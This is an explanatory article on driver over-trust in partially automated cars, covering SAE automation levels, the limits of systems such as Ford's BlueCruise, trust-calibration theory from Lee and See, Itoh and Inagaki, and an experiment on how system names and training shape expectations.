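# Over-trust in partially automated driving: what it is and how it arises

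## What driver-assistance systems do and what they leave to the driver

In partially automated driving, a car controls its own steering and speed while the person in the driver's seat supervises it and remains responsible for what happens. Drivers over-trust the system when they expect it to do more than it can. They may then watch the road less, pick up a phone, or take back control too late. Whether an expectation is too high depends as much on the system's abilities and limits as on the driver.

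### Cruise control, lane centring, and the two together

With adaptive cruise control, the driver sets a speed and a following distance. The system slows the car when it comes up behind slower traffic and accelerates again once the lane is clear. It detects the vehicle ahead by radar, usually with the help of a camera behind the windscreen. Lane centring steers the car to keep it midway between the painted lines on either side, which the camera detects. A weaker function, lane keeping assistance, acts only when the car begins to drift out of its lane.

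The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives one of the fullest public descriptions of the combination. It covers two collisions in early 2024, both involving a Ford Mustang Mach-E running Ford's system, BlueCruise, which has two modes. In hands-on mode, the driver must keep applying some force to the wheel, and the system works at up to 113 mph (182 km/h) on any road with visible lines and wide enough lanes. In hands-free mode, the driver may let go of the wheel, but only at up to 80 mph (129 km/h) and only on selected highways for which the car carries a detailed map. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, these highways total 130,000 miles in North America.

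Hands-on systems are much more common than hands-free ones, at least at Ford. The company told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles had some form of combined steering and speed control, most of them only the hands-on version (*Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2025).

Both modes rely on driver monitoring to check that somebody is supervising. A sensor measures force on the steering wheel, and a camera tracks where the driver's eyes and head point. In the Mach-E, warnings start after 15 seconds without steering input in hands-on mode, or after 5 continuous seconds of looking away in either mode. Detecting hands and gaze does not necessarily keep drivers attentive.

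### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has numbered driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 since 2014, and these levels are the usual way to describe how the car and the driver divide the work. At Level 0 the car can at most warn the driver or brake briefly in an emergency. At Levels 1 to 3 the car and the driver share the driving, and whoever must act when the system fails or reaches a limit is called the fallback. At Levels 4 and 5 the car does not need a human to take over.

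| SAE level | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road | Fallback | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | System does one (steering or speed), driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control alone |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control with lane centring |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system signals | Motorway traffic-jam system that drives by itself |

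The sharpest change in the driver's role comes between Levels 2 and 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an American public-education campaign, explains that you are driving when Level 2 is engaged, even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, but not when Level 3 is engaged. The level does not depend on whether drivers take their hands off the wheel or on how they behave. The standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* assigns each party an expected role, so a driver who stops watching the road under plain cruise control still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level describes how the designers intended the driver and the system to divide the work, and over-reliance means leaving to the system what the driver should do.

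Automatic emergency braking is not part of this scheme, and cars at any level can have it. It brakes hard when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Because cruise control also works the brakes, drivers can confuse the two. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* gives this confusion as an example of over-trust, in which a driver relies on cruise control, a comfort feature, when an emergency stop is needed.

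Every system at Levels 1 to 3 also has an operational domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. *Levels of Automation* lists road types, speeds, weather and geographic area as examples, and is published by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American car makers' association. The domain of hands-free BlueCruise includes the mapped highways. But at Level 2, a car inside its domain can still meet things it cannot deal with. Both crashes the NTSB investigated happened on an interstate highway with hands-free mode engaged.

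### Limits that the driver cannot see

Drivers can easily notice some limits. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free BlueCruise, the system switches to hands-on mode and the icon on the instrument panel changes. If the lane lines disappear, the system cannot stay engaged. The car can display these limits because it has measured the condition it cannot handle. But no display can show an object that the sensors have missed or the software has discarded.

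Stationary vehicles are the best-documented case. Radar is good at measuring how fast an object is approaching, but everything fixed to the ground approaches at the car's own speed, so a stopped car has much the same radar signature as a road sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment. A cruise control that braked for every such echo would brake on motorways that were clear ahead, with traffic close behind. Many makers therefore designed it to ignore stationary objects in some or all conditions, leaving the driver to respond to them.

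How much driver-assistance systems leave to the driver has changed. In an older owner's manual, Volvo Cars warned that its adaptive cruise control did not brake for slow or stationary vehicles, people, animals, bicycles or motorcycles. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions*, a manual page for a more recent car, describes a narrower limit. Above about 30 km/h (20 mph), the system ignores a stationary vehicle if its target changes to that vehicle from a moving one. This could happen if the car is following a van at 80 km/h and the van swerves around a broken-down vehicle. With nothing left to follow, a cruise control ordinarily speeds up towards its set speed.

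Ford set a much higher threshold. On the 2021 to 2024 Mach-E, cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle at highway speed; NHTSA gives the threshold as 62 mph (100 km/h) and the NTSB as 65 mph (105 km/h). Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because the sensors more often pick the wrong target at long range. "Stationary" here covers only vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, so the restriction does not apply to a car that they have tracked as it braked to a halt. A driver may therefore see the system stop behind queues many times without learning how it treats a car that was already stopped when the sensors first detected it.

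According to the NTSB, the owner's manual carries general warnings, including that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but does not mention the speed threshold. NHTSA found that owners of Ford vehicles who complained often described the lack of braking for a stopped or slow vehicle as unexpected and said they had had to brake hard. Some drivers therefore learned of the limit when the car did not brake as they expected, though the complaints can't establish how many drivers hold the wrong belief because owners who complain are not a random sample.

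Emergency braking only partly closes the gap. Ford's manual says it works on stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, but company representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to detect a stopped car with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes, at highway speed and at night. Safety ratings did not cover such conditions either. When Ford built these cars, the US government's programme tested emergency braking against a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), and the European one at no more than 80 km/h.

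In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) when it hit a stopped car. Its sensors detected the car 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of roughly 13 metres, but the software's confidence that the car was a threat was too low to trigger the brakes. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

The old rule that cruise control ignores stopped vehicles no longer holds in general, though a version of it still applies at motorway speeds. This evidence covers only three makers, and the claim that Ford's approach matches the rest of the industry comes from Ford itself. Because systems vary, drivers who switch makes cannot assume that the same rule applies to their new car. A new US standard, FMVSS 127, will require emergency braking on nearly all new light vehicles from September 2029, and the NTSB considers that its tests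 address the circumstances of the two crashes. However, the standard governs emergency braking and does not establish when cruise control will slow down on its own.

Other limits shift from day to day. André Wiggerich of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute points out in *Development of a Modular Tool for Safety Assessments of Human-Machine-Interaction* that one Level 2 system can behave quite differently on the same commute depending on weather, lighting, traffic and speed. All such systems do some of the hazard detection, but how much depends on the design. BMW's 2016 assistant adapted to speed signs only after the driver confirmed, and it did not slow for curves or roundabouts. The 2019 version adapted to signs and slowed for curves and roundabouts without prompting. The driver's formal duty was the same in both cars, but the newer one left the driver fewer tasks that would be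 reminders of that duty.

### Reaching the limit at Level 2 and at Level 3

The definition of Level 2 does not require the system to warn the driver before it reaches a limit. The driver must already be watching, because the system may fail to detect an object or respond to it wrongly, and what the driver sees on the road may be the only warning. SAE International (2021) states on its public chart that the driver must supervise constantly and "steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety".

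At Level 3 the system monitors the road. It must detect when it is about to leave its operational domain, or when something has gone wrong, and issue a takeover request, which tells the driver to resume driving. SAE calls this a "request to intervene". SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, adds that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, which gives a driver who may have been reading time to respond. The driver need not watch the road but must stay able to respond, so sleeping is ruled out.

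Level 2 and Level 3 differ in the duties they assign, and neither guarantees how well a system performs. If a Level 3 system failed to detect a stopped car, it would have no more basis for signaling the driver than a Level 2 system would. The blog Safe Autonomy (2021) stresses that SAE's document is not a safety standard, and argues that a Level 2 or Level 3 car built to the bare minimum is unlikely to be safe. A maker that promises Level 3 has to be confident that the system will catch everything that matters within its domain, and the easiest way to do that is to keep the domain small.

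### What is on sale in late 2026

Mercedes's Drive Pilot, one of the first Level 3 systems approved for series production cars, worked only in limited conditions. A reposted, and so second-hand, article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), lists these as congested motorways, speeds up to 64 km/h, clear weather, daylight and detailed maps. In these conditions, the driver could watch a film. Germany approved the system at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. Mercedes has since left it out of the new S-Class and the revised EQS, and its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has conceded that it had limited practical use.

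BMW has similarly left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series, blaming weak demand, but is still developing the technology, Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. General Motors plans to put its first "eyes-off" system in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

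Level 2 systems are becoming more common and more capable. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government evidence review, lists Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples on the market. It also describes a newer type that can begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change without driver input and is already in use, mainly in the United States, Canada, Japan and China.

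Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro steers and brakes from the start of a trip to the destination, including through junctions and city traffic, but it is still Level 2. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, notes that the driver must keep hands on the wheel and pay attention throughout; a separate hands-free highway mode is due in the US in spring 2027. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that an early-access programme for the point-to-point system begins in some Californian cities in December 2026. The industry calls such products "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". SAE does not define these levels, and the Department for Transport warns that the labels can confuse people about what the technology can do and what the driver must still do.

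## What over-trust means and how it differs from appropriate reliance

A label such as "Level 2++" can give drivers the wrong idea of what the car can do and lead to the wrong behaviour, such as looking away from the road for long stretches. Researchers usually call what a driver expects of the system "trust" and how the driver uses it "reliance". The two often go together, but some drivers expect too much of the system and still drive carefully, and others know exactly where it stops working and text anyway.

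### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. For a driver, it might be cruise control, and the goal is to arrive unhurt.

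Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See objected that these definitions confuse trust with everything else that affects behaviour. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver who has watched cruise control follow traffic for months believes that it keeps its distance. The driver then feels comfortable letting it control the speed (trust), plans to use it on the next long trip, and switches it on (reliance).

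Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next. One driver may trust cruise control but leave it off because the motorway stretch is too short to make it worthwhile. Another may doubt the system but use it anyway because they are tired. Lee and See include workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill among the other influences, and conclude that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Reliance also varies in degree. A driver using the system may keep a foot over the brake or may read.

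Studies of whether drivers who trust a system more also watch the road less have had mixed results, according to *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025). In that paper's experiment, 40 people drove a simulator with a Level 3 system and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. One drive was in sunshine. In another, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how well the drive went. In this riskier drive they reported lower trust, took over more often and watched the road more. Reliance fell along with trust, but the rain and drifting could have made people more watchful regardless of trust, so the result does not show that lower trust caused the extra watching.

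Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, further divides the driver's side into reported trust, intention to delegate, actual use, and understanding of the system's limits. Readiness to drive is separate from all four, since a person may willingly hand over the driving but be unable to resume it, or distrust the system but be able to step in.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Whether a driver's trust is too high or too low depends on what the system can do. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. More trust is therefore not always better, although Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that some researchers still try to maximize it, whatever the technology.

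A car's abilities vary, so one point on the graph can't describe them all. Lee and See therefore add the idea of resolution, meaning how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A lane-centring system might handle nearly every bend on a dry road but only four in five in heavy rain. A driver who trusts it almost equally in both conditions has poor resolution. That driver's trust could be right on average yet slightly too low in the dry and far too high in the rain.

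Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts the steering and the speed control separately, and hands-free mode separately from hands-on mode. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's capability, for example falling when low sun shines into the camera.

Walker and colleagues likewise hold that a driver's trust can be well calibrated for some situations and poorly for others, especially new ones. They would measure experience by the number of different situations a driver has met with the system, rather than by kilometres alone. Ten thousand kilometres of wide motorway curves teach a driver little about how the system handles junctions or roadworks. Drivers may also find it harder to keep their trust specific to each function if carmakers put navigation advice,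 explanations and help with the driving behind one conversational voice. Drivers who gain confidence from good route advice might then rely more on the system's driving, though Feng offers this as a hypothesis, not a finding.

Lee and See connect poor calibration with two terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Over-trust can lead to misuse, which is over-reliance on automation and can cause people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Distrust can lead to disuse, which is neglecting or under-using automation, commonly because of false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance. This leaves people with whatever tasks remain and makes misuse more likely. At Level 2 the remaining task is to watch a machine that seldom needs help, so whoever designed that task may be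 partly responsible when drivers do it badly.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers distinguish calibration from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI model's advice. That count measures reliance, but judging calibration also requires knowing how good the advice was.

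They also argue that calibration makes sense only where somebody can tell a correct output from a wrong one and the standard for correctness doesn't change. In their example, a hiker is choosing a path as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly picks the shorter path, but the hiker slips on it and is hurt. Calibration suits driving better, because a car either brakes for a stopped vehicle or does not. But nobody can list every situation on public roads in advance, and a software update can change the system overnight. The standard for judging trust in a car is therefore only partly known and can change.

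Under a stricter test, which Benk and Sokol take from earlier work, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a driver trusts a system because of the car's brand, and the system happens to be trustworthy, that trust is well calibrated but not warranted.

### A wrong judgement and a wrong action

Itoh and Inagaki (2013), in *Human’s Overtrust in and Overreliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, object that people often use "over-trust" and "over-reliance" as synonyms. They argue that over-trust concerns the driver's diagnosis of the situation, while over-reliance concerns the choice of action.

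The definitions of over-trust and over-reliance go back to Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*. Over-trust means wrongly concluding that a system is trustworthy, and over-reliance means wrongly deciding to rely on it because of that conclusion. In *信頼・不信・過信* ("Trust, distrust, over-trust"; 稲垣, 2018), Inagaki adds that people who over-trust do not notice that the situation calls for caution.

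Warning systems illustrate the difference between over-trust and over-reliance. Suppose roadside equipment alerts a driver to cars approaching on a crossing road hidden behind buildings. If an alert has always come when there was a car, the driver may take silence to mean that the road is clear. Assuming that an alert will always come is over-trust, and driving into the crossing without looking is over-reliance.

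For over-trust, Itoh and Inagaki ask which aspect of the system the driver overrates, what the driver trusts, and how often the driver gets to see the system at work. For over-reliance, they ask what kind of action the driver selects, what benefit the driver expects from it, and how much time remains to step in.

Inagaki applied an earlier version of this scheme to cruise control and emergency braking. Drivers see cruise control work every day, so they easily form a mental model of what it does and what its limits are. They may then apply that model to a situation that looks familiar but differs slightly. Relying on cruise control also lets them relax a leg or concentrate on finding the way, and they usually have time to override it. By contrast, most drivers never see emergency braking operate. It acts for a few seconds, too short a time for drivers to do anything useful with the attention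 saved, and if it brakes wrongly they cannot correct it in time. Inagaki concludes that drivers might well over-trust emergency braking, but would hardly over-rely on it at the risk of their lives.

This question was under debate in Japan, where emergency braking at the time was meant only to soften collisions, not avoid them. Regulators had worried that drivers would stop paying attention if the car took every safety action itself. Inagaki's argument against that worry is incomplete because it covers only what a driver could gain during the emergency. A driver who thinks of emergency braking as a safety net can gain from it throughout the trip, by following more closely or glancing at a phone more often.

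### Itoh's model

Itoh, in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, expressed trust and trustworthiness as probabilities. The designers of a system intend it to work in a certain set of situations. Each situation *s* has some probability of occurring, and in each the system has some probability of doing its job. Trustworthiness is the average success rate, with every situation weighted by how often it occurs:

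T_d = Σ P(success | s) · P(s)

The *d* stands for design. Itoh's example is a cruise control that can brake at up to 0.25 G, which slows the car by about 9 km/h every second. The situations differ in how much braking they need.

| Braking needed | Share of situations | Success rate | Contribution to T_d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 G | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 G | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 G | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

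The contributions add up to 0.98, so the system fails on one occasion in 50. The sum excludes situations that need more than 0.25 G because the designers never meant the system to handle them, so its inability to do so does not lower its trustworthiness.

The driver's trust, T_h (*h* for human), has the same form, but every term in it is the driver's own estimate. The driver in the example has felt the system brake at up to 0.2 G, thinks this is about its maximum, and has never seen it fail. The driver estimates that 0.1 G is enough in 60% of cases and that the other 40% need up to 0.2 G. So T_h = 1.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.4 = 1.0.

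The driver's trust of 1.0 is higher than the system's trustworthiness of 0.98, but Itoh does not count this as over-trust, because the driver expects braking only up to 0.2 G and the system can provide 0.25 G. If anything, this driver will step in earlier than necessary. The two values are averages over different lists of situations, so it means little that one is larger.

This verdict assumes that the system fails only when the car needs more than 0.2 G, the level up to which the driver is certain of success. The failures all occur in situations that need 0.15 to 0.25 G, and Itoh describes them as failures to reach 0.25 G, so the driver's certainty is justified. If the system also failed occasionally when the car needed only 0.18 G, the driver would be overrating it there, though not by much.

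Suppose the car is the same, but the driver thinks the system can brake at 0.35 G and so adds to the list a group of situations that need between 0.2 and 0.35 G. If the three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the driver is certain of success in all of them, T_h is again 1.0, but this driver over-trusts the system. Braking from 100 km/h to a stop takes about 112 metres at 0.35 G and about 157 metres at 0.25 G. If the car ahead stops at 0.35 G and the driver leaves the braking to the system, the driver's car needs about 45 metres more road. Itoh also put drivers in this situation in a simulator, and a few of them crashed.

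Since the totals cannot tell the two drivers apart, Itoh compares their beliefs with the design piece by piece, and calls trust excessive if at least one of these is true:

- The driver overrates the probability of success in a situation that the designers had in mind. A driver who is certain of getting 0.25 G would be overrating a system that fails to deliver it one time in ten.
- The driver expects the system to work in situations beyond the design. The driver who counts on 0.35 G is an example.
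- The driver misunderstands the function, and expects something that the system does not do at all. Itoh's example is expecting a conventional cruise control, which ignores stationary objects, to slow down for a stopped queue.

In principle, a well-made system should always succeed in the situations its designers had in mind. Where it doesn't, Itoh thinks the main task is to make it more reliable. The other two errors can occur even when the system works perfectly.

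Whether a driver has misunderstood the function or gone beyond the design can depend on the car. If cruise control never brakes for stationary vehicles, a driver who expects it to has misunderstood what it is for. Ford's version on the Mach-E ignores them only at highway speed, so a driver who expects it to brake for them at that speed is mistaken about the conditions in which it works. The difference matters for prevention. Itoh has proposed showing the braking limit on the instrument panel so that drivers don't expect too much deceleration, but writes that nobody has established a way to prevent them from misunderstanding a function.

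Itoh acknowledges that nobody has shown that drivers arrive at their overall trust by anything like this sum, and that people's guesses may not obey the rules of probability. The designers' list of situations also belongs to the manufacturer, so drivers may not be able to see all of it. Ford's manual, for example, did not mention the speed above which cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, so even a conscientious owner could not have checked that belief against the design.

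### Four aspects of a system that drivers overrate

Lee and Moray (1992) distinguished four dimensions of trust: foundation, performance, process and purpose. Inagaki's *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (2016) gives an example of how a driver can overrate each.

Foundation is the assumption that the system conforms to the laws of nature and the rules of society. For example, a driver may assume that cruise control will obey traffic rules, when it only follows the car ahead, and so end up stuck in a traffic jam in the middle of a junction. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* describes a similar case, in which an imported car's system misreads a traffic sign unique to Japan. In 2011 Inagaki set foundation aside on the grounds that driver-assistance systems usually meet it, but it matters more now that such systems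 follow traffic through cities.

Performance is the expectation of consistent, desirable behaviour. For example, lane centring has worked perfectly so far, so the driver concludes that it will work anywhere. At a junction, the system loses the lane markings and the car enters the oncoming lane.

Process concerns how the system works. Many drivers never read the manual and assume that the details don't matter. 稲垣 describes a type of lane keeping that switches itself off when it registers no steering from the driver for some time. A driver who does not know this rests one hand lightly on the wheel, watches the system hold the lane on a straight road, and decides to let it take a gentle left-hand bend. The car carries straight on towards the line on the right, and the driver has to turn the wheel in a hurry. The system could have managed the bend, so the driver had not overrated its ability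 but had misunderstood when it switches itself off.

Purpose concerns the intention behind what the system does. For example, cruise control may not slow down when another car seems to be cutting in. A driver who can't see why, but assumes the system must have a good reason, is making an error about purpose. So is a driver who mistakes cruise control for emergency braking.

These dimensions only partly match Itoh's three conditions. Itoh links situations beyond the design to performance and misunderstood functions to purpose, but links none of the conditions to process. The driver on the left-hand bend fits best under situations beyond the design, if "driver not steering" counts as part of the situation. Lee and See use three of the dimensions, leaving out foundation, and point out that people infer one from another. People guess how a system works from what it does, and then guess what it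 is for from how they think it works. A long run of good performance can therefore mislead a driver. After months of smooth braking behind moving traffic, the driver may wrongly guess that cruise control looks for obstacles in general.

### Three hard cases

A driver who knows that a Level 2 system can miss a stopped car but texts anyway is not over-trusting it, because none of Itoh's conditions applies. Authors would disagree about whether this is over-reliance. Inagaki's definition requires over-trust, and Lee and See describe misuse as something that people do "inadvertently", so neither covers deliberate texting. It seems better to call it over-reliance whatever the driver believes, because the driver is relying on the system to watch the road and the danger is the same.

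*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) divides bad decisions about automation into recognition errors, appraisal errors and action errors. People make a recognition error when they do not realise that they can choose between automatic and manual control, an appraisal error when they misjudge how well one or the other would do, and an action error when they knowingly pick the worse option. Over-trust leads to appraisal errors, while a driver who texts despite knowing the system's limits makes an action error. Better instructions might help with over-trust, but this driver already knows what they would explain.

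A driver can know the system's limits and still misjudge how often they come up. In Itoh's example, suppose the driver knows that the system fails one time in ten when it has to brake hard, but thinks that such braking makes up 2% of occasions instead of 20%. This driver expects a failure once in 500 occasions, when the true figure is once in 50. The driver has no wrong belief about any particular situation, so none of the three conditions is met, yet the driver is far too confident in the system overall to be called well calibrated.

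Drivers can also judge the car correctly but overestimate their own ability, for example by believing that a glance at the road every few seconds leaves them time to step in. *Driving behavior model considering driver’s over-trust in driving automation system* calls this over-confidence and treats it separately from over-trust in the system. Walker and colleagues would include it in calibration, since drivers decide whether to rely on the car partly based on whether they expect to be able to regain control.

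A driver can over-trust the system while still watching the road. The four participants who crashed in Itoh's simulator were awake, undistracted and looking ahead, but they braked too late. They over-relied on the system, because they left it to do braking that they should have done themselves, but they were not complacent in the sense of checking it too seldom. If they had trusted it just as much but braked early out of habit, they would have over-trusted it without over-relying on it, and probably would not have crashed.

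This case also shows a disagreement about when over-trust begins. *Driving behavior model considering driver’s over-trust in driving automation system* requires both that the driver trusts the system and that the system cannot respond. On a strict reading, a driver who wrongly expects the car to stop for a stationary queue over-trusts it only once a queue appears, not while the motorway is empty. For Itoh, the mistaken expectation is enough. Itoh's view is better for explaining how over-trust arises, since the driver has usually formed the expectation long before meeting the queue. Its drawback is that it makes over-trust difficult to observe, because nothing may go wrong for a long time.

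The last case is full trust in a system that never fails. Itoh says explicitly that complete trust is correct if T_d is 1 and the driver's expectations stay within the design. Walker and colleagues agree that in theory people should always trust such a system, but they consider 100% reliability unfeasible in anything as complex as a self-driving car.

In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) give guidance on interpreting a questionnaire about trust in technology. They treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible over-trust and consider moderate to high trust desirable. Their data come from surveys about police facial recognition (711 people) and biometric payment (227 people), so the cut-offs may not carry over to cars. The answer is a reasonable warning sign, because a driver who trusts any current system completely is probably wrong about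 something. But it can't define over-trust, because it doesn't account for how good the system is.

Drivers can also easily mistake a system that has never failed them for one that never fails. Even a system that performs its own function perfectly can leave the driver with work to do. For example, a Level 2 system that always kept its lane and its distance would deserve full trust for both tasks, but it might still not detect a ladder lying on the road.

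### Over-trust and appropriate reliance at Levels 1, 2 and 3

Appropriate reliance means using the system where it can do the task, and supervising or driving where it cannot. The driver's job differs by level of automation, so watching a film is over-reliance at Level 2 but can be appropriate at Level 3.

At Level 3, the driver must answer takeover requests. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces the SAE role descriptions, adds that the driver must be receptive to failures of the vehicle itself that affect the driving, such as a burst tyre.

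| SAE level | Appropriate reliance | Over-trust (what the driver expects) | Over-reliance (what the driver does) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for example cruise control alone | Leaves the speed to the system, steers, watches the road, and brakes when the system cannot | That cruise control will brake for any obstacle, or as hard as an emergency requires | Waits for cruise control to brake for a stopped queue that it ignores |
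| 2, partial automation | Leaves steering and speed to the system, keeps watching, and steps in without waiting for a warning | That the system will notice every hazard, or always give a warning before it reaches a limit | Reads messages, or sees the hazard and leaves the system to deal with it for too long |
| 3, conditional automation | Does other things within the operational domain, and stays able to take over on request | That the system will cope outside its domain, or will keep driving for as long as the driver likes after a request | Falls asleep, or carries on with a film after the request |

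Distrust also looks different at each level. A Level 3 driver who never takes their eyes off the road gains little from the system but does no harm, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time.

The Level 2 row currently applies to far more people than the Level 3 row. About 28% of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had a partial automation system, according to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, and the share is rising.

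Appropriate reliance can also change during a trip. A driver using Mercedes's Drive Pilot could watch a film in a motorway jam. Once the jam cleared and the system asked the driver to take over, continuing to watch would have been over-reliance, even though neither the car nor the driver's opinion of it had changed.

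## What drivers believe before they use the system: names, advertising and instructions

Most drivers have expectations of a partial automation system before they first use one. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, advertised for volunteers to drive a car that could "accelerate, brake, and stay in its lane" by itself. They had the impression that many of the people who turned up expected a car that could drive itself, at Level 3 or above, although the advertisement described a Level 2 system.

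Drivers pick up such beliefs from many sources, some of them unreliable. Singer and Jenness cite blind interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston, many of whom gave inadequate or inaccurate descriptions of safety-critical systems. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, searched YouTube for "Tesla Autopilot" and got about 204,000 results. One video showed a driver playing cards while the system was on. Few people know enough to correct what they see. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, cites a 2016 survey in which only 17% of drivers correctly answered a question that tested their understanding of adaptive cruise control.

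### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how difficult the road is or how confident the driver feels that day. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including its reputation, and later from watching it work. Names, advertising and instructions mainly affect learned trust, and they supply most of what a new driver knows about the system.

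There is little evidence on how age affects trust. Russell and colleagues describe a 2015 simulator study by Gold and others in which people over 60 trusted an automated system more than people under 30 did, although the researchers had told everyone about its limits. Hoff and Bashir found no consistent difference between men and women. The two large American experiments described below add little on age or sex. Singer and Jenness balanced their groups by age and sex but did not compare results by either, and Russell and colleagues adjusted their results for age without testing its effect.

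Earlier experience seems to have mixed effects. According to DeGuzman, in a test car, people who had used cruise control and lane keeping together spent more time looking at a side task than people who had never used them. But in another study, drivers familiar with adaptive cruise control took over sooner than novices when something happened that the system could not handle well. Both findings could be true, since a person can look away for longer and still know better when to step in. People who choose to buy these systems may also differ from other drivers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of experience.

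### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness did their study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. They recruited 90 drivers from the Washington, DC area who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. Everyone drove the same Cadillac CT6 with its hands-free system, Super Cruise, but the researchers covered the logos and invented two names for the system. Half the participants learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved.

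Within each half, 15 people read a guide, 15 watched a video of about seven minutes and 15 rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a motorway. The DriveAssist video showed a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive video showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The DriveAssist text warned that the system "does not work reliably in all conditions", while the AutonoDrive text said it would feel "like you're riding on rails".

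Singer and Jenness's claim that neither version contained false information is debatable, because the AutonoDrive materials called the system "self-driving" and "autonomous", and no Level 2 system is either under the SAE definitions. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of a careful description with an oversold one than to a comparison of two accurate descriptions with different emphasis.

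After the training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly chose the statement that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. The two groups differed in what they thought the car would do. The researchers described 18 driving conditions and eight potential collisions, and asked whether the system would cope without any action from the driver. They asked again after each person had driven about 31 miles with the system on a quiet motorway. The table gives the percentage who answered "probably" or "definitely" in some of these situations.

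| Situation | DriveAssist, before | DriveAssist, after | AutonoDrive, before | AutonoDrive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alongside starts moving into your lane | 4 | 18 | 42 | 49 |
| Construction worker standing in your lane | 16 | 20 | 27 | 29 |
| Slower motorcycle ahead | 53 | 76 | 82 | 80 |
| Stopped traffic ahead | 67 | 76 | 91 | 98 |
| Tight curve, with the set speed too high | 27 | 62 | 56 | 67 |
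| Roadworks where the lanes have shifted | 2 | 16 | 11 | 24 |
| Badly faded lane lines | 9 | 0 | 13 | 20 |

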